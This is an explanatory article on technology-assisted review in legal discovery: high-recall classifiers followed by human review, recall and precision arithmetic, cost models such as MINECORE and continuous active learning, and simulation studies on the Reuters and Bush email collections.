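# High-recall classifiers followed by human review: the design, its costs and the evidence from technology-assisted review

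## How the two-pass design works

High-recall classification with human review is a way to find a rare kind of item in a collection too large for people to read. Software first flags every item that might qualify, then people read the flagged items and discard the ones that do not. Lawyers are the heaviest users and call it technology-assisted review (TAR). That term covers any document review in which software, usually trained on human labels, picks or ranks the documents. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes similar tasks in other fields, such as searching for clinical trials in medicine and monitoring social media for hate speech.

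A hypothetical company has to hand over every email about one of its products. It holds 100,000 emails, of which 1,000 (1%) are about the product, but at the start nobody knows which ones they are or how many there are. That proportion is ordinary. In 2009 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises, set legal search tasks on a collection of 569,034 emails. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that 0.3% to 1.5% of the emails qualified, depending on the topic, with a median of 0.6%.

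The company's duty comes from discovery, the process in a civil lawsuit by which each side can demand documents from the other. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, describe the US version. The requesting party writes its request without having seen the other side's files. The producing party must make a reasonable search and turn over all responsive documents, meaning those that fall within the request, whether or not they matter much to the case. It may hold back privileged documents, such as letters between the company and its lawyers. A court can punish a party for leaving out responsive documents or for burying them among irrelevant ones. The law requires reasonable effort in proportion to the dispute, not perfection. Discovery is mainly a feature of common-law countries. In Germany, a party to a lawsuit can demand only documents that it can identify one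 by one.

### Recall, precision and the threshold

To train a classifier, people first label some emails as responsive or not. The software breaks each email into features, usually words, phrases or fragments of words, and estimates how well each feature separates the two groups. It then scores every other email. The user picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every email that scores above it.

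Every email now falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a responsive email that the classifier flags, and a false positive is an irrelevant email that it flags. A false negative is a responsive email that scores below the threshold, and a true negative is an irrelevant one below it. Three proportions follow from the counts:

- Prevalence (lawyers say richness) is the share of the whole collection that is truly positive. Here it is 1%.
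- Recall (sensitivity, in medicine) is the share of all truly positive items that a step finds: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- Precision is the share of the flagged items that truly are positive: true positives / (true positives + false positives).

Accuracy, the share of emails labeled correctly, is no use at this prevalence because a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate.

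These measures depend on knowing which emails are truly responsive. In practice, a person, often a senior lawyer, judges a sample, and those judgements serve as the gold standard. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, call the infallibility of that standard a "convenient fiction", since equally competent reviewers disagree about many documents.

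Moving the threshold trades recall against precision. Three hypothetical settings for the 100,000 emails:

| Threshold | Emails flagged | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 550 | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50% | 91% |
| Middle | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 250 | 75% | 75% |
| Loose | 5,000 | 950 | 4,050 | 50 | 95% | 19% |

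The loose setting flags only about 4% of the irrelevant emails, but there are 99,000 of those, so the ones it flags outnumber the responsive ones by more than four to one. Any classifier that makes even occasional mistakes has this problem when prevalence is low. The returns also shrink as the threshold is lowered. Going from strict to middle adds 450 flagged emails and finds 250 more responsive ones, so reviewers read fewer than two emails for each new find. Going from middle to loose, they read twenty. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, describe both extremes as familiar faults in practice, with reviewers reading needless documents when the threshold is too low and productions missing responsive documents when it is too high.

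### Two ways to use the scores

Precision-first labelling takes the strict row.

1. Train the classifier on emails that people have labelled.
2. Set the threshold so high that nearly everything above it is responsive.
3. Accept the flagged emails with little or no checking. The other side receives 550 emails, 50 of which it should not have had.
4. Treat the remaining 99,450 as not responsive, although 500 of them are.

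The two-pass design takes the loose row.

1. Train the classifier in the same way.
2. Set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all the responsive emails. The classifier's selection of what people will see is the first pass, and here it comes to 5,000 emails.
3. Have people read each of the 5,000 and keep or reject it. This is the second pass. Reviewers who made no mistakes would reject 4,050 and keep 950.
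4. Leave the other 95,000 unread. They form the discarded set (lawyers say null set), and 50 responsive emails lie in it. The share of the discarded set that is truly positive, about 0.05% here, is the elusion rate.

On these figures, the second design finds 450 more responsive emails and sends over no irrelevant ones, but reviewers have to read 5,000 emails. Oard and Webber report that reviewers at TREC in 2006 averaged 24.7 documents an hour. At that speed, the second pass would take about 200 hours, while reading the whole collection would take about 4,000.

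The first pass uses a loose threshold because reviewers can correct false positives but never see false negatives. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, argue that flagging too much adds review work but destroys no information, while anything the first stage misses is lost to every later stage. One of their examples is a research team that wants labelled sentences about diversity policy from company annual reports. A keyword list or classifier selects candidate sentences, and annotators label them. If the selection misses indirectly worded sentences, the annotators never see them, so the dataset contains none and a model trained on it can't learn from them.

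The asymmetry is imperfect because a reviewer who can correct a false positive can also reject a true positive. That mistake produces a false negative, and usually nobody looks at the rejected email again. High recall in the first pass is therefore not enough. Reviewer recall is the share of the true positives shown to reviewers that they keep. End-to-end recall is the share of all truly positive items in the collection, flagged or not, that survive every step, including human review. It is the product of the recalls of the separate steps. The figure of 950 emails above is correct only if reviewer recall is 100%, which no study of real reviewers would support.

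### From keyword lists to language models

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, describes how teams of lawyers in the 1990s and earlier spent months in warehouses reading paper. Lawyers call this linear review, and its cost grows in proportion to the size of the collection. When documents became electronic and multiplied, lawyers turned to keyword searches, which select documents by the words and phrases they contain, and people read only the selected documents.

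Yang and colleagues treat a keyword list as a yes/no classifier. On that view, the two-pass design is older than machine learning in this field, and the quality of the first pass is what changed later. A keyword list produces no scores, so loosening it means thinking of more words rather than moving a threshold. Keyword lists also tend to miss many relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack report that keyword searches at TREC found on average 57% of the responsive documents in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008, on different topics each year. They also describe a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files of a case about a train accident until they believed they had at least 75% of what they wanted, when they actually had about 20%.

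Vendors next offered "concept search", a loose term for anything beyond matching words, such as adding related terms to a query or grouping similar documents. Supervised learning, which lawyers named predictive coding, entered civil litigation in the mid-2000s, and a US federal court first approved it in 2012. Early systems mostly replaced the keyword list with a trained classifier. Lawyers labelled a training set, tested the model on a separate control set, and repeated this until the results were good enough. Then they froze the model, scored the whole collection and read the documents that scored above a threshold.

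Continuous active learning (CAL) does away with the frozen model. The process begins with one or more responsive documents, which may even be made up for the purpose. The software scores the collection, people label some of the top-ranked documents, the model retrains on those labels, and the ranking changes. This goes on until very few of the top-ranked documents are responsive and those few add nothing new or important. There is no threshold as such, but the stopping point does the same job: whatever nobody has reached by then becomes the discarded set. CAL softens the asymmetry a little, since a responsive email that ranks low early on can climb after retraining, and its fate is open until the review stops. Grossman and Cormack know of no more effective protocol for reviews in which people read everything before it goes out. (They own the trademark on the name.)

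Language models are the latest replacement for the classifier. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, a company that sells such a tool, describe a procedure much like early predictive coding. A lawyer writes a prompt that describes what is responsive, and this prompt replaces the training examples. The model classifies a control set, people label the same documents without seeing the model's labels, and the lawyer revises the prompt until the two sets of labels agree well enough. Keeling and colleagues compared the relevance calls of Relativity's tool with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a past matter and measured 89% recall and 85% precision.

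ComplexDiscovery's *From Deployment to Discipline* (2026), an industry survey from the first half of 2026, reported that 69% of organisations were deploying language models or generative AI, though the published percentages would fit a sample as small as 49. In England and Wales, a litigator at Hogan Lovells told the Law Gazette that firms were already testing generative AI in review, as a layer on top of TAR.

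### Filtered and unfiltered review

Any of these classifiers can be used with or without a human second pass. Cormack and Grossman call a review filtered when reviewers decide which flagged documents count toward the result, and unfiltered when every flagged document counts. They needed the terms because a 2026 case study had compared one tool's filtered result with another's unfiltered result.

Results for a classifier alone and for a classifier followed by human review measure different things. In the loose row of the table, the classifier alone has 95% recall and 19% precision. If reviewers then check the documents it flags at the same threshold, precision rises steeply, but recall stays the same or falls because reviewers can remove documents from the flagged set but cannot add any. Comparing only the recall figures could therefore make one classifier look like two of different quality.

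Filtered review is the usual choice in litigation. According to Grossman and Cormack, a company wants to read documents before handing them over so that it can mark confidential ones, hold back privileged and irrelevant ones, and learn about its own case. Unfiltered review makes sense when that reading costs more than the risk it removes. Their examples are cost-sensitive clients, collections with few privileged or confidential documents, and "second requests", the large document demands that US antitrust authorities issue in merger investigations.

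Precision-first labelling is one form of unfiltered review. Another is to set a loose threshold and skip the human pass. The company in the example would then hand over all 5,000 flagged emails, and the other side's lawyers would have to find the 950 relevant ones.

### Phases and passes

The legal literature has its own "two-phase" reviews, and the phrase has nothing to do with a first and second pass. Yang and colleagues define a two-phase workflow as one that separates training from review: people first label documents to build the classifier, and the review of what it flags comes afterwards. In a one-phase workflow every document that people review also trains the model. Lawyers often call the two-phase kind TAR 1.0 and the one-phase kind TAR 2.0. How many phases a review has does not settle whether a person checks the flagged documents, as four common arrangements show:

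| Arrangement | Phases | Human check of flagged documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword list, then reading of the hits | Two | Yes (filtered) |
| Trained classifier, then reading of what it flags | Two | Yes (filtered) |
| CAL | One | Yes (filtered) |
| Model agreement of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division | Two | No (unfiltered) |

The Justice Department's agreement is the one most likely to be mistaken for a two-pass design, because it has two phases. In the second phase, nobody checks the classifier's decisions on responsiveness, although the producing party will usually still screen for privileged documents. Continuous active learning (CAL) has a single phase but includes both passes, alternating between them batch by batch.

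The term "first-pass review" can also be confusing. Lawyers generally use it to mean the initial reading by junior or contract lawyers, and Cormack and Grossman use "first-pass reviewer" in the same way. Those lawyers carry out the second pass as defined above, after the classifier has selected the documents they will read.

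## What the arithmetic of two passes shows

A responsive document has to survive both passes, so end-to-end recall is first-pass recall × reviewer recall. Two steps with respectable recall can therefore combine into a poor result. In Grossman and Cormack's examples, if the classifier finds 70% of the responsive documents and reviewers keep 70% of those, the whole review finds 49%. If each step has 85% recall, the review finds 72%. Some teams also run a keyword search before the classifier to shrink the collection, which adds a third factor. Three steps at 70% recall find 34% of the responsive documents, and three at 85% find 61%. For this reason, Grossman and Cormack advise against keyword searches before TAR, cost aside.

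The 70% is their estimate of the most that a competent reviewer is likely to achieve. When two equally competent teams judge the same documents, each agrees with no more than about 70% of the other's "responsive" labels, so a reviewer scored against someone else's judgements is unlikely to do better. On this assumption, a review could reach 70% end-to-end recall only with a perfect first pass.

Final precision also depends on the reviewers' specificity, the share of irrelevant items they reject. The number of true positives left after review is the classifier's true positives multiplied by reviewer recall, and the number of false positives left is its false positives multiplied by (1 − reviewer specificity).

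### A worked example

This example uses the same 100,000 emails, 1,000 of them responsive, and a slightly different classifier. On a strict setting, the classifier has 60% recall and 90% precision. It flags 667 emails, of which 600 are responsive, and the company accepts them all without reading them. On a broad setting, it has 95% recall and 20% precision. It flags 4,750 emails, 950 responsive and 3,800 not, and people read them. Nobody reads the other 95,250 emails, which include the remaining 50 responsive ones.

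The result of the broad setting depends on the reviewers. Both groups of reviewers in the table reject 98% of the irrelevant emails, but the careful ones keep 95% of the responsive emails and the weak ones keep 60%.

| Design | Emails read | Responsive emails kept | Irrelevant emails kept | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict classifier, no review | 0 | 600 | 67 | 60% | 90% |
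| Broad classifier, careful reviewers | 4,750 | 903 | 76 | 90% | 92% |
| Broad classifier, weak reviewers | 4,750 | 570 | 76 | 57% | 88% |

With careful reviewers, the two-pass design finds 50% more responsive emails than the strict classifier, with slightly better precision. With weak reviewers, it does worse than the strict classifier on both measures, even though people have read 4,750 emails.

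The break-even point follows from the product rule. The two designs have equal recall when 0.95 × reviewer recall = 0.60, so reviewer recall must exceed 0.60/0.95, or about 63%. A better first pass barely helps, since even one that flagged every responsive email would lower the break-even point only to 60%. That is uncomfortably close to what studies have measured: Grossman and Cormack cite two in which reviewer recall averaged 59.3% and 50.3%. (Those figures count any disagreement with the gold standard as an error. A fair comparison would score the strict classifier against the same standard.)

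To match the strict classifier's 90% precision, the careful reviewers must reject at least 97.4% of the irrelevant emails they see. If they rejected only 90%, they would let 380 through and precision would fall to 70%.

The weak reviewers lose the most responsive emails among those the classifier scored highest. The broad set contains all 600 responsive emails that the strict setting would have accepted, and these reviewers discard 240 of them. Suppose the company instead accepts the 667 top-scoring emails unread and sends only the other 4,083 for review. The weak reviewers now keep 210 of the remaining 350 responsive emails, for a total of 810. Recall is 81% and precision 85%, and the reviewers read 667 fewer emails. This assumes that they are as accurate on the lower-scoring emails as on the full set, which may be optimistic because lower-scoring emails are probably harder to judge.

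### When both passes miss the same items

The product rule is exact if reviewer recall means the share that reviewers keep of the responsive emails they see. If reviewer recall is instead measured on a random sample of all responsive emails, multiplying it by the classifier's recall gives the right answer only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Often they won't be. For example, the classifier and the reviewer could both miss an email that refers to the product by a nickname.

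Suppose 900 of 1,000 responsive emails are plain and the other 100 are oblique. The classifier catches every plain email and half of the oblique ones, and the reviewers would do the same if they read everything. Each has 95% recall when tested alone, and multiplying the two figures gives about 90%. But the classifier passes on 900 plain emails and 50 oblique ones, and the reviewers keep all 900 and 25 of the 50. End-to-end recall is 92.5%, which is higher than the product because the classifier has already removed half of the responsive emails that the reviewers would have rejected. If the classifier and the reviewers missed exactly the same emails, it would be 95%.

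Overall recall is thus higher when the two passes share blind spots. But all the lost emails are oblique ones, and only 25% of the oblique emails survive both passes. A party that cares about candid or evasive messages would find little reassurance in the overall 92.5%.

The losses are also hard to detect. If the same reviewers search the unread emails for misses, they will recognise only 25 of the 50 oblique ones there, and they will not count the 25 they rejected earlier. They will conclude that the collection holds 950 responsive emails and that they found 925 of them, or 97%. Estimating recall requires judgements from someone who can recognise what the reviewers overlook.

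### Three zones for a single item

Accepting some emails unread and reviewing others worked better for the weak reviewers than treating every flagged email alike. The same idea can be worked out for one item at a time. Let p be the probability that the item is positive, c the cost of having someone review it, m the cost of missing a positive item and f the cost of accepting a negative one. Reviewers keep a share s of the positive items they see and, to keep things simple, never accept a negative one. The expected costs are:

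- Discard the item unread: p × m
- Accept it unread: (1 − p) × f
- Have someone review it: c + p × (1 − s) × m

The last line includes a penalty for misses because the reviewer may reject a positive item. Review is cheaper than discarding when c + p(1 − s)m < pm, which simplifies to:

p > c / (s × m)

Review is cheaper than accepting the item unread when c + p(1 − s)m < (1 − p)f, or:

p < (f − c) / (f + (1 − s) × m)

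Between these two boundaries, a person should look at the item. Below the lower one it should go unread into the discarded set, and above the upper one it should count as positive without a check. Suppose that a review costs $1, a miss $50 and a wrongly accepted email $20:

| Reviewer recall | Discard if p is below | Review if p is between | Accept unread if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
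| 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% and 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 2.1% and 84% | 84% |
| 60% | 3.3% | 3.3% and 47.5% | 47.5% |

Using weak reviewers hardly changes the lower boundary. An email with a 5% chance of being responsive is still worth showing to them, because without review it would certainly be discarded. The upper boundary falls by half, because among emails that are probably responsive, reviewers have few false positives to remove and many responsive emails they could discard by mistake.

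The review zone exists only if c is less than s × f × m / (f + m), which is $13.57 here for reviewers with 95% recall and $8.57 for those with 60%. If a miss costs less than c/s, no item is worth reviewing just to avoid missing it. As f grows, the accept zone shrinks towards zero. f is very high in litigation where a wrongly accepted document might be a letter to the company's own lawyer, so the ordinary two-pass design, in which people read everything flagged, is close to the best policy there.

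The figures change a little if reviewers also wrongly accept some negative items. At 2% of the negative items they see, the lower boundary for the careful reviewers rises from 2.1% to 2.9%. Yang and colleagues point out that, in practice, c varies with the phase of the review and with whether the document is relevant.

Whether the threshold is too low under this rule depends on the emails that score just above it, not on the average flagged email. The broad classifier's flagged set is 20% responsive overall, but the emails just above the threshold are much less likely to be responsive. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the emails with a score of 2% should be responsive. Many classifiers rank items sensibly but produce uncalibrated scores, so someone has to convert the scores before applying the rule.

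### Which items people should check first

A team that can't review everything in the middle zone has to choose which documents to review first. Berardi, Esuli and Sebastiani studied a version of this problem known as semi-automated text classification, in which software labels every document positive or negative and a person then checks some of the labels and corrects the wrong ones. Unlike the usual second pass, this can recover a document that the classifier wrongly rejected.

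The obvious plan is to start with the labels in which the classifier has least confidence. In *Utility-Theoretic Ranking for Semi-Automated Text Classification* (Berardi, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2015), they show that this is generally not the best order, because correcting a false positive and correcting a false negative can be worth different amounts. They measured quality by F1, a common score that combines precision and recall:

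F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The strict classifier in the worked example has 600 true positives, 67 false positives and 400 false negatives, so its F1 is 0.72. Removing all the false positives would raise F1 to 0.75, an average gain of 0.00045 per correction. Recovering all the false negatives would raise it to 0.97, an average gain of 0.00062 per correction. Correcting a false negative therefore raises F1 about 1.4 times as much as correcting a false positive. One method for ordering the review multiplies the gain from a correction by the probability that the label is wrong, and reviewers check the documents with the highest product first.

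They tested this on 3,299 Reuters news stories in 115 categories, with a simulated checker who corrected every error encountered and checked 10% of the stories on average. They scored each ordering by how much more error it removed than a random order would. Their method scored 109% higher than the least-confident-first order with one learning algorithm and 51% higher with another. The gains varied greatly between collections, and were only 10% and 9% on a set of 50,216 medical abstracts.

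F1 is an odd measure of what a litigant cares about. Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur (2018), in *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege*, measured expected cost in dollars instead. Their method, MINECORE, handles responsiveness and privilege together. The company either produces each document (hands it over), lists it in a log of privileged documents or withholds it as not responsive.

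1. Two classifiers estimate the probability that each document is responsive and the probability that it is privileged. The software provisionally assigns the document to whichever place has the lowest expected cost of error.
2. The software calculates how much a human judgement on responsiveness would reduce that expected cost. Junior reviewers start with the documents where the saving is largest and stop when it no longer covers the price of a review.
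3. Senior reviewers do the same for privilege, at a higher price per document.

Reviewers read a document when review is expected to reduce the cost of errors by more than the review itself costs, so they don't always read the documents most likely to be responsive. In one illustration, a responsiveness review costs 1 unit. For a document that is 85% likely to be responsive and 25% likely to be privileged, review would cut the expected error cost from 1.51 units to 1.06. That saves only 0.45 units, so no junior reviewer reads it. Another document is only 22% likely to be responsive but 45% likely to be privileged. A junior reviewer reads this one because review would cut its expected error cost from 1.65 units to 0.49, a saving of 1.16.

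No public collection had labels for both responsiveness and privilege, so Oard and colleagues simulated the task on 199,328 Reuters stories. They used 120 pairs of news categories, with one category in each pair playing the part of "responsive" and the other "privileged". Two lawyers and a technical expert each supplied a set of costs based on a real case. All three put the price of review at $1 per document for responsiveness and $5 for privilege, but they differed widely on the price of mistakes:

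| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of withholding a document that should go over | $15 | $8 | $1 |
| Cost of handing over a privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Median total: MINECORE | $73,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Median total: classifiers alone | $94,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Median total: CAL | $108,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Median total: full manual review | $248,000 | $248,000 | $248,000 |

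On the first expert's costs, MINECORE was the cheapest method for all 120 pairs, and it never sent more than 9.5% of the documents for responsiveness review. On the second expert's costs, it saved only about 2% compared with the classifiers alone. On the third expert's costs, it sent nothing to a human. That expert put the cost of disclosing a privileged document at $1,000, but withholding any document loses at most $1, so a $1 review cannot save money.

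The comparison is limited evidence against CAL. Oard and colleagues had CAL review the number of documents calculated to be best for MINECORE, and they admit that this may favour their method. CAL also withheld every document that people had not checked, whereas MINECORE can hand over documents that nobody has read. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2023) stress this difference in *Improved risk minimization algorithms for technology-assisted review*. They also doubt MINECORE's assumption that costs simply add up, since a few mistakes of one kind may do no harm while many have serious consequences.

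The most important assumption here is that reviewers never make mistakes. In the three-zone table, the upper boundary is 95% with perfect reviewers but 47.5% with reviewers who have 60% recall. Software configured for perfect reviewers would send these less accurate reviewers many probable positives that it should have accepted without review.

A reviewer's recall also depends on how the review is done. In *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery*, Vinjumur (2018) had four lawyers look for privileged emails with and without on-screen cues, such as the roles of the people named in a message. Scored against one senior attorney's judgements, all four had significantly higher recall with the cues, and three had significantly lower precision. Against a second senior attorney's judgements, only one of the four gains in recall was significant.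 The study is small, but it suggests that changing how people work can raise their recall while lowering their precision, much as lowering the threshold does for a classifier.

### When precision-first labelling wins

Precision-first labelling is most clearly the better choice when the second pass is weak. Below the break-even point, 63% in the worked example, human review costs money and also lowers recall. Even above that point, the strict classifier can be the better choice if reviewing is expensive or missing an item does little harm. With careful reviewers, the two-pass design finds about 300 more responsive emails than the strict classifier but requires 4,750 reviews, or nearly 16 for each extra find. At $1 a review, each extra find costs about $16, which is worth paying if a miss costs $50. At $5 a review, each costs about $78, and the company would do better to accept the misses.

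Sometimes a reviewer needs only some of the positives. A lawyer who wants 50 clear examples to show to a client, or to train another classifier, would have to read about 56 emails from the strict set but 250 from the broad one. The 50 from the strict set will tend to be typical, plainly worded emails, so they are a poor guide to the variety in the collection.

### When only the total matters

A company might want to know how many of its emails concern the product without needing to know which ones. Counting the emails that either classifier flags would give the wrong number. The strict one flags 667 and the broad one 4,750, but the true number is 1,000. Medical testing has the same problem. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) gives the example of an antibody test that detects every true case and wrongly flags just 1% of everyone else. If 1% of the population has the antibodies,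 nearly 2% will test positive.

Epidemiologists correct for this with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The flagged share of a collection consists of true positives and false positives:

flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Here recall and specificity are those of the classifier. Solving for the true share gives:

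true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The broad classifier flags 4.75% of the emails. Its recall is 95%, and its specificity is 96.16% because it wrongly flags 3,800 of the 99,000 irrelevant emails. From these figures, the formula gives an estimate that 1% of the emails, or 1,000, are relevant. That total includes the relevant emails the classifier missed, even though nobody has found them. The strict classifier's figures give the same estimate.

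Someone has to estimate recall and specificity, usually by labelling a random sample. For rare items, the estimated total is very sensitive to specificity. If the company believed that the broad classifier's specificity was 97%, which is less than one percentage point too high, the formula would put the total at about 1,900 emails. At 95%, the total would be negative. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like this means the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

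In their own example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity figure, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. The correction also requires the error rates to be the same in the sample used to measure them and the one being corrected, so a company could not safely use figures from another case.

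The simplest alternative is to ignore the classifier and label a random sample of the whole collection. A sample of 2,000 emails would contain about 20 responsive ones and give an estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of roughly 220. Labelling 500 of the emails that the classifier flagged and 1,500 of those it did not takes the same labour but reduces the standard error to about 100. Most such samples will contain at most one responsive email from the unflagged part, so the estimate of what the classifier missed remains imprecise. The labels also need to be more accurate than those from routine review, because if the labellers overlook 30% of the responsive emails, the estimated total will be about 30% too low.

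## Cost models, simulations and prices

The worked examples so far used an assumed number of emails that a classifier would flag at a given recall. With a real collection, nobody knows in advance how much people will have to read. Researchers study this by simulation. They take a collection that people have already labelled in full and run a review method on it, looking up the existing label whenever the method selects a document for a person to read. They can then count exactly how many documents a reviewer would have read by the time the review reached 50%, 80% or 95% recall. They can also repeat the review hundreds of times, which nobody could afford with paid lawyers.

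Much of this work uses the same two collections. One is RCV1-v2, which contains 804,414 Reuters news stories with codes for 658 categories, any of which can stand in for a legal request. The other contains 274,124 emails to and from Jeb Bush when he was governor of Florida. Training the 541,733 models for Yang and colleagues' 2021 cost study on these collections took three weeks of computing.

### The cost of the next positive

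Yang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *Goldilocks*, define two common measures of effort. Depth for recall, or DFR@x, is the share of the collection that people must read to reach recall x. Work saved over sampling compares this with reading in random order, where finding 95% of the positives means reading about 95% of the collection:

WSS@x = x − DFR@x

The broad classifier in the worked example reaches 95% recall after reviewers read 4,750 of 100,000 emails, so its DFR@95% is 4.75% and its WSS@95% is 90.25%. WSS is a poor guide to cost when positives are rare, because doubling the reading to 9,500 emails would only lower WSS to 85.5%.

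Both measures describe a whole review. Whether to carry on reading, like where to set the threshold, depends on marginal precision, the share of positives among the next documents in the ranking:

documents read per additional positive = 1 / marginal precision

At 50% marginal precision, reviewers read two documents on average to find the next positive, and at 1% they read a hundred. A ranking puts the documents most likely to be positive first, so marginal precision falls as the review goes on, and the last few points of recall take the most reviewing.

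*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, reports real prices from a lawsuit over the failure of an Irish insurer. Ten barristers, paid at commercial rates, searched 169,000 documents for ten topics. They searched for each topic twice, once with continuous active learning (CAL) and once with a leading provider's tool. The plan was to stop when marginal precision stayed below 5% for three consecutive batches of 200 documents. Depending on the topic, CAL cost between €2.25 and €8.15 per relevant document found, and the provider's tool cost between €4.81 and €20.15.

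Those are averages, and the marginal cost was much higher. On the first topic, CAL cost €3.37 per relevant document, and 58% of the documents people read were relevant, so reading one document cost about €1.95. At 5% marginal precision, each further relevant document would have cost about €39.

CAL's average cost over the ten topics was 44% of the other tool's. One likely reason is that the provider's tool filled 30% of the reviewers' queue with middling or random documents meant to improve the model. Three of the CAL reviews ended early because the case settled, so they never reached the expensive final stage. But on the six topics where both reviews finished, the ratio was still 42%. CAL's developers are among the co-authors, and the provider has since changed its tool so that users can remove the extra documents.

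### The 2014 experiments

CAL owes much of its reputation to a simulation published in 2014. Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared it with two simpler ways of choosing training documents:

- In simple active learning, people label the documents about which the classifier is least certain. At some point training stops, and they read the documents that the final classifier ranks highest.
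- In simple passive learning, people label documents chosen at random, then read what the final classifier ranks highest.

Four of the eight review tasks came from TREC and four from real legal matters. The table shows how many documents, in thousands, people would have had to read to reach 75% recall, including those read for training. "Best" means the training-set size that turned out to need the least reading, which a real team could not have known in advance.

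| Task | Prevalence | CAL | Simple active, 2,000 training documents | Simple active, best | Simple passive, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 237 | 7 | 56 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 34 | 12 | 26 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 43 | 6 | 99 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 55 | 13 | 35 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 210 | 12 | 85 |
| B | 1.52% | 8 | 119 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 3.92% | 18 | 60 | 18 | 37 |

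Even with the benefit of hindsight, random training needed roughly 2 to 16 times as much reading as CAL. Random samples contain few examples of anything rare. On task 203, a random starting set of 1,000 documents contained only two responsive ones, and CAL needed 637,000 documents when it started from that set, rather than 6,000.

Simple active learning nearly matched CAL only when training stopped at the right moment. On task 201, stopping after 2,000 documents raised the total from 7,000 to 237,000. CAL avoids this risk because it keeps training throughout the review, although someone still has to decide when the review ends.

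TREC then turned this kind of simulation into a shared test. Roegiest, Cormack and colleagues, in *TREC 2015 Total Recall Track Overview*, describe its purpose as evaluating methods that work with a human assessor to get recall as close to 100% as practicable. The organisers also wanted a sealed environment where systems could process sensitive documents without participants seeing them. For the second track, in 2016, *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) introduced a way to compare methods without an infallible gold standard. The tracks have ended, but researchers still use their baseline software, a free implementation of CAL, and their labels for the Bush emails.

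### Four unit costs

The 2014 experiments counted every document as the same amount of work. In practice, law firms sometimes want senior lawyers to label the training documents, since each of those labels affects the fate of many other documents. Yang and colleagues cite rates of up to $1,000 an hour for associates and perhaps $40 for contract lawyers. The documents differ too. A subject line may be enough to dismiss an irrelevant email, while a responsive one may need a full reading and a check for privilege. Their model therefore has four unit costs:

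| | Positive document | Negative document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training phase | α_p | α_n |
| Review phase | β_p | β_n |

Suppose that people label t training batches of b documents each and find Q_t positives, while the recall target requires Q. If they stop training before they reach the target, they have to read down the final ranking until they have found the rest. Call the number of documents this takes ρ_t. The total cost is then:

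α_p × Q_t + α_n × (bt − Q_t) + β_p × (Q − Q_t) + β_n × (ρ_t − Q + Q_t)

The first two terms are the cost of training, and the last two are the penalty for stopping training before it reaches the target. The last two are zero if training alone reaches the target. A continuous process like CAL is therefore a two-phase review with an empty second phase, so the same equation covers both kinds of review.

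This invented example uses the 100,000 emails, a target of finding 800 of the 1,000 responsive ones, and batches of 200. Costs are in units of the cheapest review. In the last column, training labels cost five times as much as later reviews, and positive documents cost five times as much as negative ones.

| Training stops after | Positives found by then | Emails read afterwards | Total: equal costs | Total: training ten times dearer | Total: training and positives each five times dearer |
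| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 batches | 300 | 1,500 | 1,900 | 5,500 | 11,500 |
| 5 batches | 600 | 500 | 1,500 | 10,500 | 18,300 |
| 7 batches | 800 | 0 | 1,400 | 14,000 | 23,000 |

When all reviews cost the same, training is in effect free, because people have to read the top-ranked documents anyway and retraining on their labels improves the rest of the ranking. When a training label costs ten times as much as a later review, another batch of 200 is worthwhile only if it saves more than 2,000 later reviews. Early batches may do that, but each one improves the classifier less than the last.

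Yang and colleagues display this with what they call a cost dynamics graph. For every batch at which training could stop, it plots the total cost as four stacked bands, one for each unit cost. The lowest point of the stack marks the best time to switch from training to review. They plotted one news category in a random fifth of RCV1-v2, or 160,882 stories, with a target of 80% recall:

- With equal costs, the lowest point came at batch 20, when training alone had practically reached the target. One continuous process was best.
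- With training ten times dearer, it came at batch 9, and switching there cost 41% less than carrying on to batch 20.
- With training and positives each five times dearer, it came at batch 6, a saving of 28%.

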